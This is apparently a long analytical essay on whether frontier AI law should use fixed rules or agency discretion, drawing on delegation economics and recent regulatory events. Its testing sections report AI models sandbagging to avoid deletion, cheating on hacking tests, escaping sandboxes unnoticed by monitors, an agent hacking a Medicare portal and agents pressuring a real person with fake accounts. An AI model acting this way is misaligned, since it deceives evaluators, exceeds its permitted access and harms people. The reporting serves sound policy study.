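Even an unbiased agency can have trouble keeping its word. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper mainly about economic policy. In one of their examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds houses on a flood plain and the government spends nothing on dams. But if people expect the government to protect any houses built there, they will build them, and the government will then find it worthwhile to build the dams. A law against building on the flood plain avoids the problem.

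A developer could treat an AI agency the same way. Suppose a new model will bring the public $2 billion in benefits but, without a certain safeguard, will cause an expected $1.5 billion in harm. The safeguard costs $100 million, cuts the expected harm to $300 million and works only if the developer builds it in during training. The agency announces that it will block any model without the safeguard, but the developer trains the model without it anyway.

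Blocking the finished model would give the public nothing, while allowing it would bring a net gain of $500 million, so an agency that cares only about the public will allow it. A developer that foresees this has no reason to pay for the safeguard. Under a rule the agency could not waive, the developer would have to include it, and the net gain would be $1.6 billion.

Developers have the opposite worry, that officials will approve a model and then change their minds. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios. If so, the approval lasted three days. A company that expects such a reversal has less reason to submit a model early or spend money meeting the agency's requests. A statute could make approval binding unless officials found materially new facts. Amazon's report might have met that condition, but officials would have had to explain what was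 new.

The public has even less to rely on because the White House has kept its testing framework secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials can abandon a commitment much more easily if outsiders cannot read it.

Reputation might make an agency's promises believable without a rule. An agency that gives way once can expect every other developer to test it, so it has a reason to keep its promise even at a loss now. This works best when the same officials expect to deal with the same companies for years. CAISI appointed or selected three heads between April and July 2026, so developers would have had little reason to believe a promise by one of them.

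A legislature could also choose an agency that is stricter than itself. The economist Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1985 that society can gain from a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, because people believe such a banker's promises. An AI agency that cared more about harm than about lost benefits might block the unsafe model in the example, and the developer would then build in the safeguard. A moderate bias towards caution can therefore be useful, which weakens the case for using rules to remove all bias.

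Legislatures break promises too. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut two major pollutants from new cars by 90 per cent by 1975. The Environmental Protection Agency granted a year's delay in 1973, and Congress postponed the deadline again in 1974 and 1977. An AI rule would face similar pressure if it kept a very popular model off the market. Still, changing a statute takes votes in both chambers and usually a president's signature, so a developer that counted on the rule being relaxed would be taking a larger risk than if it had to persuade only one official.

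### Whether rules bind in practice

Officials who cannot change a rule can still decide not to enforce it. Bank supervisors, for example, have sometimes let failing banks stay open despite rules meant to force their closure. The FRONTIER Act sets a large daily penalty for disobeying an emergency order, but the penalty would do little to deter developers who expected the government not to collect it.

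A clear rule makes it easier to spot when officials fail to act. If the statute requires them to restrict any model that scores above a certain mark on a hacking test, anyone who knows the score can see whether they did. Under a standard such as "acceptable risk", officials can say they judged the risk acceptable. The clear rule loses this advantage if officials also control whether the score becomes public.

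Some rules work without the agency enforcing them. An emergency order that lapses after 45 days ends even if every official wants to keep it, and a statute can automatically allow a developer to release its model if the agency misses a testing deadline. Both rules limit how strict the agency can be. A statute can also limit leniency automatically, for example by barring release until an independent tester certifies a result, but this gives the tester much of the power that the legislature wanted to keep from the agency.

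Rules also bind a strict agency better than a lenient one, because a developer that receives an unlawful order has the money and the motive to sue, although Anthropic chose to negotiate in June. Nobody has a comparable motive when the agency unlawfully fails to act against a developer, so a floor may have little effect unless the statute gives someone a right to sue.

Fixed rules don't remove lobbying either, because companies can lobby the legislature that writes them. One of Stigler's own examples was a numerical rule, the maximum weight that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He found that the limits tended to be higher where farmers owned more of the trucks, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Legislators had apparently adjusted the limits to suit powerful interests.

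Companies can also lobby over a compute threshold or revenue tier set in statute, and OpenAI and Anthropic are already promoting their own proposals for federal law. Opponents and journalists can usually follow lobbying over a bill more easily than a telephone call to an official, and the lobbying does not start again with each model. But if a company gets a favourable number into the law, the agency cannot correct it, and the public has to wait for Congress to pass another law.

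## Agency information and the case for judgement

An agency with wide discretion could correct an outdated number without waiting for Congress. People who prefer judgement to fixed rules expect frontier AI to require many such corrections. Their argument assumes that important facts will emerge after the statute is passed, that the agency can learn them, and that it can act on them sooner than the legislature could. All three assumptions must hold, since an agency cannot use its discretion to respond to a danger it does not know about.

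### Facts that appear after the statute

The monitoring of AI agents is a recent example. Developers commonly use a second AI model as a monitor, which reads an agent's actions and its chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a task) and can block a harmful step. A legislature in early 2026 could reasonably have required such monitors. In May, however, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that this kind of oversight was likely to weaken. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that by December AISI's tests showed several properties that the oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A developer could have kept obeying the rule while it protected the public less and less. Compute thresholds have become outdated in much the same way.

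Legislators who expect change can write conditions into a rule, for example by requiring extra safeguards for any model that escapes from a named test environment. This works as long as the legislature can pick a good test in advance and the test stays good.

A better objection is that information arriving after a statute passes usually concerns facts, such as how likely a model is to cause harm. How much risk to accept for a given benefit is a question of values, which a legislature can answer now. Congress could require that a model's benefits be worth at least twice its expected harm and leave only the estimates to officials. New facts therefore justify less discretion than supporters of judgement sometimes want.

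### What rules and standards cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), an economic analysis of how precise laws should be, treats the choice between rules and standards largely as a question of when to pay for information. Lawmakers who write a rule pay for the research once, before anyone acts. Under a standard, people must pay advisers to predict what the law requires, and officials must work out its content when a case comes up. A rule is therefore worth its initial cost when the same question arises often. Millions of people drive on the same roads, so it is cheaper to set a speed limit than to judge each driver's speed separately.

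Let *F* be the cost of working out a rule, *r* the cost of applying it to one model, and *s* the cost of applying a standard to one model. The rule is cheaper if it will apply to more than

*F* ÷ (*s* − *r*)

models. With invented figures of $20 million for the research, $200,000 for each use of the rule and $1 million for each use of the standard, the rule pays for itself after 25 models. If developers release ten covered models a year and the rule is out of date after one year, the standard is cheaper. If the rule lasts four years, it covers 40 models and the rule is cheaper. How long a rule stays accurate matters as much as how many models developers release.

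The answer also differs between parts of the same statute. An agency may have to decide ten times a year whether a new model is too dangerous to release, but questions about how to store weights or when to report an incident come up constantly. By Kaplow's reasoning, rules are better for storage and reporting even if a standard is better for release. An agency can also save money under a standard by publishing its first decision with reasons, because later developers can then rely on it almost as they would on a rule.

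But these sums are small compared with the cost of a mistaken release decision. If a model is worth $5 million a day to the public, a needless month of delay costs $150 million, more than seven times as much as the research for the rule. The small number of releases is therefore a weak argument for judgement, because a rule that covered just a few models would be worth paying for if it led to better decisions.

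Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is set from how complex the law is. A rule can have many exceptions, and an official can apply a standard crudely. If a compute threshold is crude, Congress could write a more detailed rule. Supporters of judgement therefore have to show that the information needed for a good rule was missing or too expensive when Congress legislated, not just that the threshold is crude.

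### A proposal to begin with principles

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, made an early case for starting with standards in frontier AI law. They call these standards principles, and give as one example a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. They recommended that governments impose such principles first, have regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. They expected the law to become more rule-based as good practice emerged.

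"From Principles to Rules", a 2024 paper on regulating frontier AI, examines nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023 and concludes that most of the requirements should stay fairly abstract for now. Lawmakers could already make some of them specific, such as which categories of information a developer must report about its models.

Under this approach, the developer interprets the principle first. It might submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, and officials would look for weaknesses in it. Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators know less than developers, but argue that judging a company's safety practices is much easier than specifying them. This is plausible when the argument has a visible gap, but less convincing when the developer has left out a test result. That is presumably why Schuett and colleagues also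 wanted regulators to have investigative powers.

The proposal depends heavily on the third recommendation, because principles without expert officials would let developers judge their own compliance. CAISI, with its small budget and frequent changes of leadership, is far from the regulator that Schuett and colleagues had in mind.

They also assumed that frontier developers were large and rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty. That is probably true, but the June order showed that the uncertainty also affects smaller customers such as Legion LegalTech.

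American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction. Regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants and moved towards broader principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island and had come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology first, whereas AI agencies start out knowing less than the industry they regulate.

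### What developers know and when they tell

A developer can watch a model throughout its training, while an agency may see it for only a few weeks before release. Legal powers of access can narrow this gap, but officials still have to know what to ask for. The developer also has a reason to withhold unfavourable findings if officials might respond by restricting the model.

Suppose a developer discovers a serious flaw. If it tells the agency, it faces a 50 per cent chance of a restriction that would cost it $500 million, an expected cost of $250 million. If it stays silent, officials have a 20 per cent chance of finding out. The penalty for silence would therefore have to exceed $1.25 billion for disclosure to be cheaper. The European Union's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover exceeds that only for companies with turnover above about $42 billion.

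An automatic ban would make the problem worse. A developer that reported a problem would then lose the full $500 million, so the penalty for hiding it would have to be $2.5 billion. If the developer knew that officials would only ask for extra monitoring costing $20 million, a penalty of just over $100 million would be enough. This is a good argument for judgement, because officials who can choose a mild response may hear about more problems. The argument holds only if developers trust officials to choose that response, and a developer that remembers the June order may not.

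A developer can also avoid unfavourable test results by not running the tests. Penalties for hiding results do not address this, so a fixed list of compulsory tests would help more here than a discretionary power.

The breach of an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 shows how long news of an incident can take to reach officials. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent hacked into the portal on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare, using an address meant for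 cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after it was sent.

About 92 days therefore passed before the institute heard of the breach. Up to 54 went by before OpenAI recorded the breach, at least 29 more before it sent the email, and nine within the Australian government. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A reporting deadline could have shortened that 29-day delay. Shortening the first delay would have required a duty to monitor agents while they run, because OpenAI could not report a breach that its staff had not noticed. A dedicated government contact for AI incidents might have prevented the nine-day delay.

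Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". A company might report a more serious incident sooner, or it might have more reason to hide it.

### What tests can miss

Officials depend less on developers' candour if they can test a model themselves. But a test is informative only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would elsewhere, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The Chinese news site's report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives figures from the institute's study:

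- In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs.
- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models managed problems of about six minutes.
- Researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it actually made, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

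Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape the sandbox in 64 per cent of runs, and it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16 per cent of all runs. The researchers tested a version without safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, but officials who relied on it would have missed many of the simpler ones.

When a model behaves well in a test, its written reasoning is one of the few places officials can look to find out why. If a model can plan a difficult task without writing anything down, officials may have only its behaviour to judge by.

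A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily change its behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) drew on Anthropic's audits, which use tools that read a model's internal state. Test awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. But cheema complained that Anthropic said almost nothing about how those choices changed the results. Without that information, an official cannot tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

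Errors occur in both directions, because a model can also do badly on purpose. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, OpenAI's o3 found a hidden note in a chemistry test saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then submitted answers that would fail, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The experimenters had planted the note, so the result does not show how often this happens elsewhere. It should still worry legislatures, because a law that publicly bans any model above a certain score creates a similar incentive.

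Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI tested five models on hacking exercises with clear rules, and they cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some searched for the answers online and others attacked systems outside the exercise. AISI treats the rates as minimums because its automated checks may have missed some cases.

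Tests are still useful. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. Surprisingly, models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is a company's evidence about its own models, but it suggests that tests can be used to rank models even if they don't accurately predict how often each will misbehave. An official could then reasonably conclude from test scores that a new model is riskier than its predecessor, but would need much more evidence to find that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

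Testing itself can also be dangerous. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had acted against real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that, in the worst case, agents running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside project and created fake accounts to press a person into approving it, though they caused no real harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and resumed most of its testing only around the start of October. During the pause, one of the world's best-equipped government testers could not fully examine the ability that had worried American officials in June.

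### False alarms and further evidence

Even a fairly accurate test can be a poor basis for a ban. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous. A test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It therefore flags 16 dangerous models and 49 harmless ones, so only about one in four flagged models is dangerous.

A rule that bans every flagged model might still be worthwhile. If each dangerous model would cause a loss of $1 billion and every model brings benefits of $50 million, the rule prevents $16 billion in losses and gives up $3.25 billion in benefits. But an official who may ask for more evidence could do better. Suppose further tests confirm 15 of the 16 dangerous models and clear 44 of the 49 harmless ones:

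| Policy | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models stopped | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Ban every flagged model | 16 | 49 | 4 |
| Restrict a flagged model only if further evidence confirms the danger | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Compared with the automatic ban, the official lets through 44 more harmless models, worth $2.2 billion in total, and one more dangerous model. The official's judgement is better if the dangerous model would cause a loss of $1 billion. If it would cause a loss of $10 billion, the ban is better, even though three-quarters of the models it stops are harmless.

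If the same second test suited every model, Congress could require it by law and ban only the models that fail both tests. This would achieve the official's results without any discretion. Judgement helps when the right evidence varies. If a model got a high hacking score by finding the answers online, officials should run the test again without internet access. If it seemed to recognise the test, they would do better to look at the developer's internal records or study the weights. A statute could list some of these responses, but probably not all of them.

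The further evidence must also be different enough to correct the original mistake. A model that cheats on one hacking test may well cheat on the next, and both results will then be wrong for the same reason. An official who fears blame might also stop all 65 models whatever the evidence shows.

Nobody knows the real share of dangerous models, and the result of the example depends heavily on it. If 200 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the same test would flag 160 dangerous models and 40 harmless ones, so four out of five flags would be right. A legislature that writes an automatic ban has to guess this share in advance. Officials can revise their estimate, but they will learn slowly. At ten covered models a year, they would need a century to see 1,000, and if 2 per cent were dangerous, they would see one dangerous model every five years on average. They could learn faster by deliberately building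 dangerous models and checking whether their tests catch them, though these may be easier to catch than models that became dangerous by accident.

### Whether the agency can act sooner

Once officials know about a danger, they can usually move faster than legislators. The Commerce Department restricted Fable the day after Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury Secretary. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, had still not come to a vote in December.

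Agencies are not always quick, however. Schuett and colleagues note that legislation usually takes longest to update, but that voluntary technical standards can also be slow when many parties have to agree. An agency that has to publish a draft regulation, take comments and answer them may need a year or more. The FRONTIER Act would add a 180-day wait for a new compute threshold. An agency's speed advantage is therefore much larger for orders about a single model than for general regulations.

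Legislatures sometimes hurry too. In 2008, with a financial crisis already under way, Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury proposed it, and left most decisions about spending the money to the Treasury. If Congress responded to an AI disaster the same way, it might give officials more discretion than it would have chosen at a calmer time.

Speed is also worth less when a decision is hard to reverse, such as approving the publication of a model's weights. A statute could let officials suspend a model quickly but make them wait longer before approving publication.

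For general regulations, Congress can reduce the delay it causes without giving the agency the final decision. It could let a new threshold take effect unless one or both chambers voted against it within a fixed period. The EU's delegated acts work roughly like this. American law allows less, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. Both chambers would have to pass a resolution, and the President could veto it, so a threshold the President supported would usually stand.

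## A model of bounded discretion

An agency can know more than Congress about a new AI model but want to treat it differently than Congress would. Economists call this a delegation problem. Bengt Holmström analysed it in 1977 and published the work in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). A simple version of the model compares the loss from the agency's bias with the benefit of its information on a single scale.

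### A rule, full discretion and a ceiling

Suppose an agency decides how many days to delay the release of each AI model. The right delay is between 0 and 100 days, and every length is equally likely. Let *t* be the right delay as a share of 100 days, so *t* runs from 0 to 1. The agency learns *t* by testing the model, but the legislature never learns it.

The legislature wants the actual delay, *x*, to equal *t*. The agency wants *x* = *t* + *b*, where *b* is its bias, so an agency with *b* = 0.2 always wants a delay 20 days longer than the legislature does. The legislature's loss is the squared error, (*x* − *t*)², which makes a 20-day error four times as bad as a 10-day one. The agency's loss is likewise the squared distance from its own target. The legislature cannot pay officials for good decisions or fine them for bad ones, so it can only limit which delays they may choose. *Communication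 in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) describes this lack of payments and fines as common in regulation.

A fixed rule of 50 days makes no use of what the agency learns. Its expected loss is

∫₀¹ (½ − *t*)² d*t* = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

Under full discretion the agency always misses by *b*, so the loss is *b*², or 0.040 when *b* = 0.2. Full discretion therefore gives a smaller loss than the rule when *b* is below 1/√12, or about 29 days.

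A third option is to let the agency choose any delay up to a ceiling of 1 − *b*, which is 80 days here. The agency still gets its way when *t* is below 1 − 2*b*, and it chooses the ceiling in all other cases. The expected loss is

(1 − 2*b*)*b*² + ∫ (1 − *b* − *t*)² d*t*, with *t* running from 1 − 2*b* to 1.

The integral equals (2/3)*b*³, so the total is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³ for *b* up to ½. With *b* = 0.2 that is 0.029.

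| Bias *b* | Fixed rule at ½ | Full discretion | Ceiling at 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The ceiling works best because it constrains the agency only when doing so helps. When the right delay is below 60 days, the ceiling has no effect. When the right delay is between 60 and 100 days, the agency would have chosen 80 to 120, and the ceiling limits it to 80. The error is then never more than 20 days and usually less. Eighty days is also the average right delay in the cases where the ceiling applies, so moving the ceiling slightly either way would increase the loss.

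The best ceiling falls as the bias grows. At *b* = 0.5, the best ceiling is 50 days. The agency never wants less than that, so it always chooses 50 days, and the ceiling works as a fixed rule.

A lenient agency, which wants *t* − *b*, needs a floor at *b* instead. With a bias of 20 days, a minimum delay of 20 days gives the same loss of 0.029. A ceiling of 80 days would have no effect, because this agency never wants a longer delay.

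According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), Holmström proved that a single unbroken range of permitted choices is best in exactly this setting. The result holds even if some delays are more likely than others. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows more generally that such a range is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

The best ceiling depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose a model that needs no delay is about 55 times as likely as one that needs 100 days, and the likelihood falls by a constant percentage with each extra day. Ball and Gao's formula then gives a best ceiling of about 53 days for an agency with a bias of 20 days. Most of the models that a strict agency wants to delay for 80 days need much less.

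### When the agency often does not know

Now suppose the agency learns *t* only with probability *p*. When it learns nothing, it chooses its best guess plus its bias, ½ + *b*, and the legislature's loss averages 1/12 + *b*². Under full discretion, the expected loss is therefore

*b*² + (1 − *p*)/12.

This is lower than the rule's 1/12 only if *b*² is less than *p*/12. With *b* = 0.2, that requires the agency to find the right answer more than 48 per cent of the time. At *p* = 0.5 full discretion does slightly better than the rule (0.082 against 0.083), and at *p* = 0.4 it does worse (0.090 against 0.083).

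A maximum delay of 50 days is still better than a fixed delay of 50 days at *p* = 0.4. This holds however rarely the agency learns *t*, provided it sometimes does and its bias towards strictness is less than 50 days. An official who knows nothing will choose the maximum, which is what the fixed rule would have required. An official who discovers that a model needs only 10 days will choose 30, which is still too long but better than 50. At *p* = 0.4, the best maximum is about 55 days, which cuts the loss to 0.070.

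The loss falls further, to 0.064, if officials may choose any delay up to 55 days or a delay of just over 85 days, but nothing in between. An official with no information would prefer 70 days and settles for 55. Only an official who has learned that the danger is above average will choose the longer delay. Semenov, in *Delegation to potentially uninformed agent*, found that the best set of choices has such a gap when the agency's bias is small or medium, and that a better-informed agency should have more freedom.

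In an AI statute, the gap might mean that officials could require ordinary safeguards or suspend a model, but could not impose a moderate precautionary delay. Such a limit would be hard to draft, because officials could achieve nearly the same delay by combining permitted measures.

### Giving officials a reason to learn

So far *p* has been fixed, as if expertise cost nothing. In practice, officials have to hire testers and run tests, and they have little reason to do so if the results have no legal effect. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe this as a trade-off in which giving a subordinate more authority encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control.

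The last column of this table measures that incentive as the reduction in the agency's own expected loss when it learns *t*, for an agency with *b* = 0.2. The legislature's losses assume *p* = 0.4.

| Delays the law permits | Legislature's loss | Agency's gain from learning |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 days | 0.083 | 0 |
| Any | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| Up to 80 days | 0.086 | 0.062 |
| Up to 55 days | 0.070 | 0.014 |
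| Up to 55 days, or just over 85 | 0.064 | 0.089 |

The 55-day ceiling suits a poorly informed agency but removes most of its reason to learn more. A legislature that tightened the ceiling each time its agency proved ignorant could end up with an agency that never learns. The gap avoids this by making ignorance unpleasant for officials, who can no longer choose the delay they would prefer when uninformed.

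Ball and Gao analyse this problem with an official who must put in effort for a chance of learning the answer. They find that the best arrangement always includes a gap when the bias is no more than 0.25 on the scale used here, and that a slightly biased official can be better than an unbiased one. If an unbiased official learns nothing, the official and the legislature have the same best guess, so the legislature cannot forbid that guess without hurting itself. With a biased official, it can forbid the official's favourite guess and still allow its own. The effect is small, since the best bias in their example is never more than about 0.045, or 4.5 days.

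The model assumes that officials want to reach the answer they believe is right. An official who mainly wants to avoid blame may place no value on the information in the last column. In that case, a legislature would do better to require the tests directly.

### How much discretion Congress has given

Members of Congress seem to follow part of this logic. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) studied 257 major American laws passed between 1947 and 1992. For each law, they took the share of provisions that left a decision to the executive and reduced it according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint, such as time limits and public hearings, the law contained.

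Discretion averaged 18 on a scale of 0 to 100. It was about four points lower when the president's party did not control both chambers. It was higher in fields where committees held more hearings, which Epstein and O'Halloran used as a sign of complexity. Both findings fit the delegation model, in which discretion shrinks with disagreement and grows with the value of expertise.

This pattern is weaker evidence of what Congress ought to do than of what it will do. Epstein and O'Halloran assume that legislators mainly want to be re-elected, so the disagreement that matters in their model is between politicians, and the public may want something else. The pattern suggests that a Congress led by the president's opponents would give the administration less discretion over AI than one led by the president's own party.

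### If the legislature misjudges the bias

A legislature has to choose its ceiling before it knows how the agency will behave. Suppose it expects a bias of 20 and sets the ceiling at 80 days. If the true bias is 40, the loss is 0.088, compared with 0.075 under the ideal ceiling and 0.160 under full discretion. If the agency has no bias, the loss is only 0.003. A moderate ceiling therefore limits the loss from a strict agency and adds little loss if the agency is unbiased.

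A legislature that knows only the size of the agency's bias can do as well as one that also knows its direction. Suppose the agency is equally likely to want 20 days too many or 20 too few, perhaps because the presidency changes hands. A floor of 20 days and a ceiling of 80 give a loss of 0.029 in both cases, because the floor never constrains the strict agency and the ceiling never constrains the lenient one.

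Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet reach a similar result for a government that changes hands between factions. Society does best with both a floor and a ceiling, but it should allow only a single policy if the bias or the difference between factions is large enough. In the example here, the floor and ceiling meet at 50 days once the bias reaches 50.

A mistake about the direction of an agency's bias does more harm when the limit is tight. A legislature that expected a strict bias of 40 days would set a ceiling of 60 days. If the agency were instead lenient by 20 days, that ceiling would raise the loss from 0.040 to 0.051, because it would stop even lenient officials from acting strongly against the most dangerous models.

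Officials' bias may also change with the danger, for example if they are relaxed about most models but panic about a few. Melumad and Shibano studied this kind of bias and found, in Ball and Gao's summary, that a range of choices is still best unless the bias is very sensitive to the facts, in which case the legislature should permit just two options.

### When leniency is the costlier mistake

Squared losses treat a delay that is 20 days too long as no worse than one that is 20 days too short. For a model that could help someone release a pathogen, this is clearly wrong. Suppose instead that each error on the lenient side costs four times as much as an equal error on the strict side:

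| Agency's bias | Full discretion | Best limit | Loss with that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict by 20 days | 0.040 | Ceiling of 90 days | 0.032 |
| Lenient by 20 days | 0.160 | Floor of 40 days | 0.096 |

The best fixed rule is now 67 days, with a loss of 0.148. The strict agency is much better than the rule even with no limit, while the lenient agency is worse than the rule unless it has a floor. Someone who thinks catastrophe is the main risk should therefore worry less about a strict agency and insist on a firm floor for a lenient one. This holds only for harms the legislature recognises. If it has underestimated how much delay harms patients or businesses, the same reasoning will lead it to tolerate too much strictness.

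A statute can also make the strictest choices burdensome for officials without forbidding them. *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2009) shows that the best arrangement can attach laborious paperwork to certain actions, even if the paperwork is useless in itself. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of a new finding every 90 days to keep an order in force has some of this effect, and the finding also gives a court something to check. Officials facing a grave danger would probably write the finding, while those with only a vague worry might let the order lapse.

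### Several models and several powers

Because an agency makes many decisions, the legislature can also limit it by capping the total delay across them. Suppose ten models come up in a year and the law allows 500 days of delay in total, which officials can divide as they see fit. A strict agency would like to delay each model 20 days longer than it needs, but 500 days is not enough, so it shortens every delay by the same amount. If the ten models need 50 days on average, each gets exactly the right delay. The expected loss is about 1/(12 × 10), or 0.008, far below the 0.029 under a separate ceiling for each model. Alexander Frankel's *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (2016) analyses such caps.

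The budget works only if the delays that different models need vary independently. If a new generation of models arrives and all ten need 90 days, the law will hold the average to 50 days just when the danger is greatest. This is a serious risk because new AI models tend to share methods and weaknesses. A budget therefore seems better suited to routine demands for documents or repeat tests than to decisions about release.

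Separate ceilings are more robust. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) studies a lasting principal who deals with a series of short-lived agents, rather like Congress with the quickly changing heads of CAISI. When the agents' biases are small, a simple threshold remains the best arrangement under almost all distributions of the facts.

As Kleiner notes, most of this research assumes that the agency decides only one thing, on a single scale. An AI agency also decides what to inspect and what conditions to attach. If the law caps the length of a delay, a strict agency can respond with harsher conditions, so capping one power may achieve less than these figures suggest.

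### Irreversible harm

The delegation model also assumes that every mistake does limited harm and that earlier decisions do not constrain later ones. Neither assumption holds once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights or a dangerous technique. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies regulation when development cannot be undone. In its analysis, the developer learns privately about harms and benefits as the technology advances, and always wants to go at least as far as the regulator does. The regulator does not know how, or how fast, the developer will learn.

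A small example adapted from theirs shows the danger. At development level *l*, a safe technology is worth *l* to both the developer and the public. A harmful one costs the developer *l* but costs the public *l* + 0.25*l*². Everyone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is safe. The developer expects to gain 0.2 from each further level and never wants to stop. The public's expected gain is

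0.2*l* − 0.1*l*².

This peaks at level 1, returns to zero at level 2, and falls to −980 at level 100. Further good news doesn't necessarily help, because each year without a disaster can make the developer slightly more confident, enough to continue but not enough to justify the growing risk to everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a firm stop, the public's loss in such cases can grow without limit.

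In the model, the policy with the best result under the worst possible pattern of learning is a one-off fee, no further charge for development up to a fixed level, and an absolute ban on going beyond it. The regulator does not intervene before that level because a developer that gives up early must have learned something bad, and the regulator, being more cautious, would agree with the decision. An extra charge at each level might push the developer to abandon a project that the public would want to continue.

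In the example, Koh and Sanguanmoo's formula puts the stop at level 2 and the fee at 0.4, the developer's whole expected gain. The formula counts the fee as compensation to the public. If money cannot make up for the harm, as with mass deaths, the stop should be closer to level 1. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that for AI the level could be the amount of computation used in training, so the stop would limit the size of training runs.

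This strengthens the case for an AI statute that sets a minimum level of strictness for irreversible steps. Limiting the agency's powers makes sense for a delay that officials can quickly end, but a lenient agency should not be free to waive the last safeguard before an irreversible step.

The drawback of planning for the worst is that the absolute stop also halts a developer with excellent evidence of safety, because the regulator cannot tell well-founded confidence from weaker confidence. Someone who thinks the worst pattern of learning is very unlikely could reasonably accept a looser limit.

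Economists also disagree about whether slowing adoption helps society learn. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) assumes that society learns about the risks as time passes, which favours gradual adoption. Joshua Gans argued in 2024 that people discover many harms only by using a technology, so delaying its use can also delay their discovery. Gans's argument is stronger for harms that start small and are reversible, such as bad advice from a chatbot, than for a model whose first serious failure could kill thousands of people.

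If the regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model is also learning, the best policy moves the stop outwards as the regulator grows more confident and inwards as it grows more worried. These moves have to follow the regulator's own evidence, since a developer who wants to continue will always report good news. The model assumes the regulator is unbiased, however, so a legislature that distrusts its agency would still want outer limits on how far officials could move the stop. A one-way power like the one the FRONTIER Act gives over the compute threshold would be a poor fit, because officials could move the stop outwards but not inwards.

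## What happened when other regulators gained or lost discretion

In the delegation model, the best limit on an agency depends on how far its aims differ from the legislature's and how much more it knows. Economists have tried to measure both for pollution and banking regulators. Congress has replaced agency judgement with fixed rules in several fields, and in 2016 it removed requirements that had stopped an agency from acting. Most of these regulators oversee hundreds or thousands of firms, so researchers can compare many similar decisions, which nobody can yet do for frontier AI.

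### Choosing which factories to inspect

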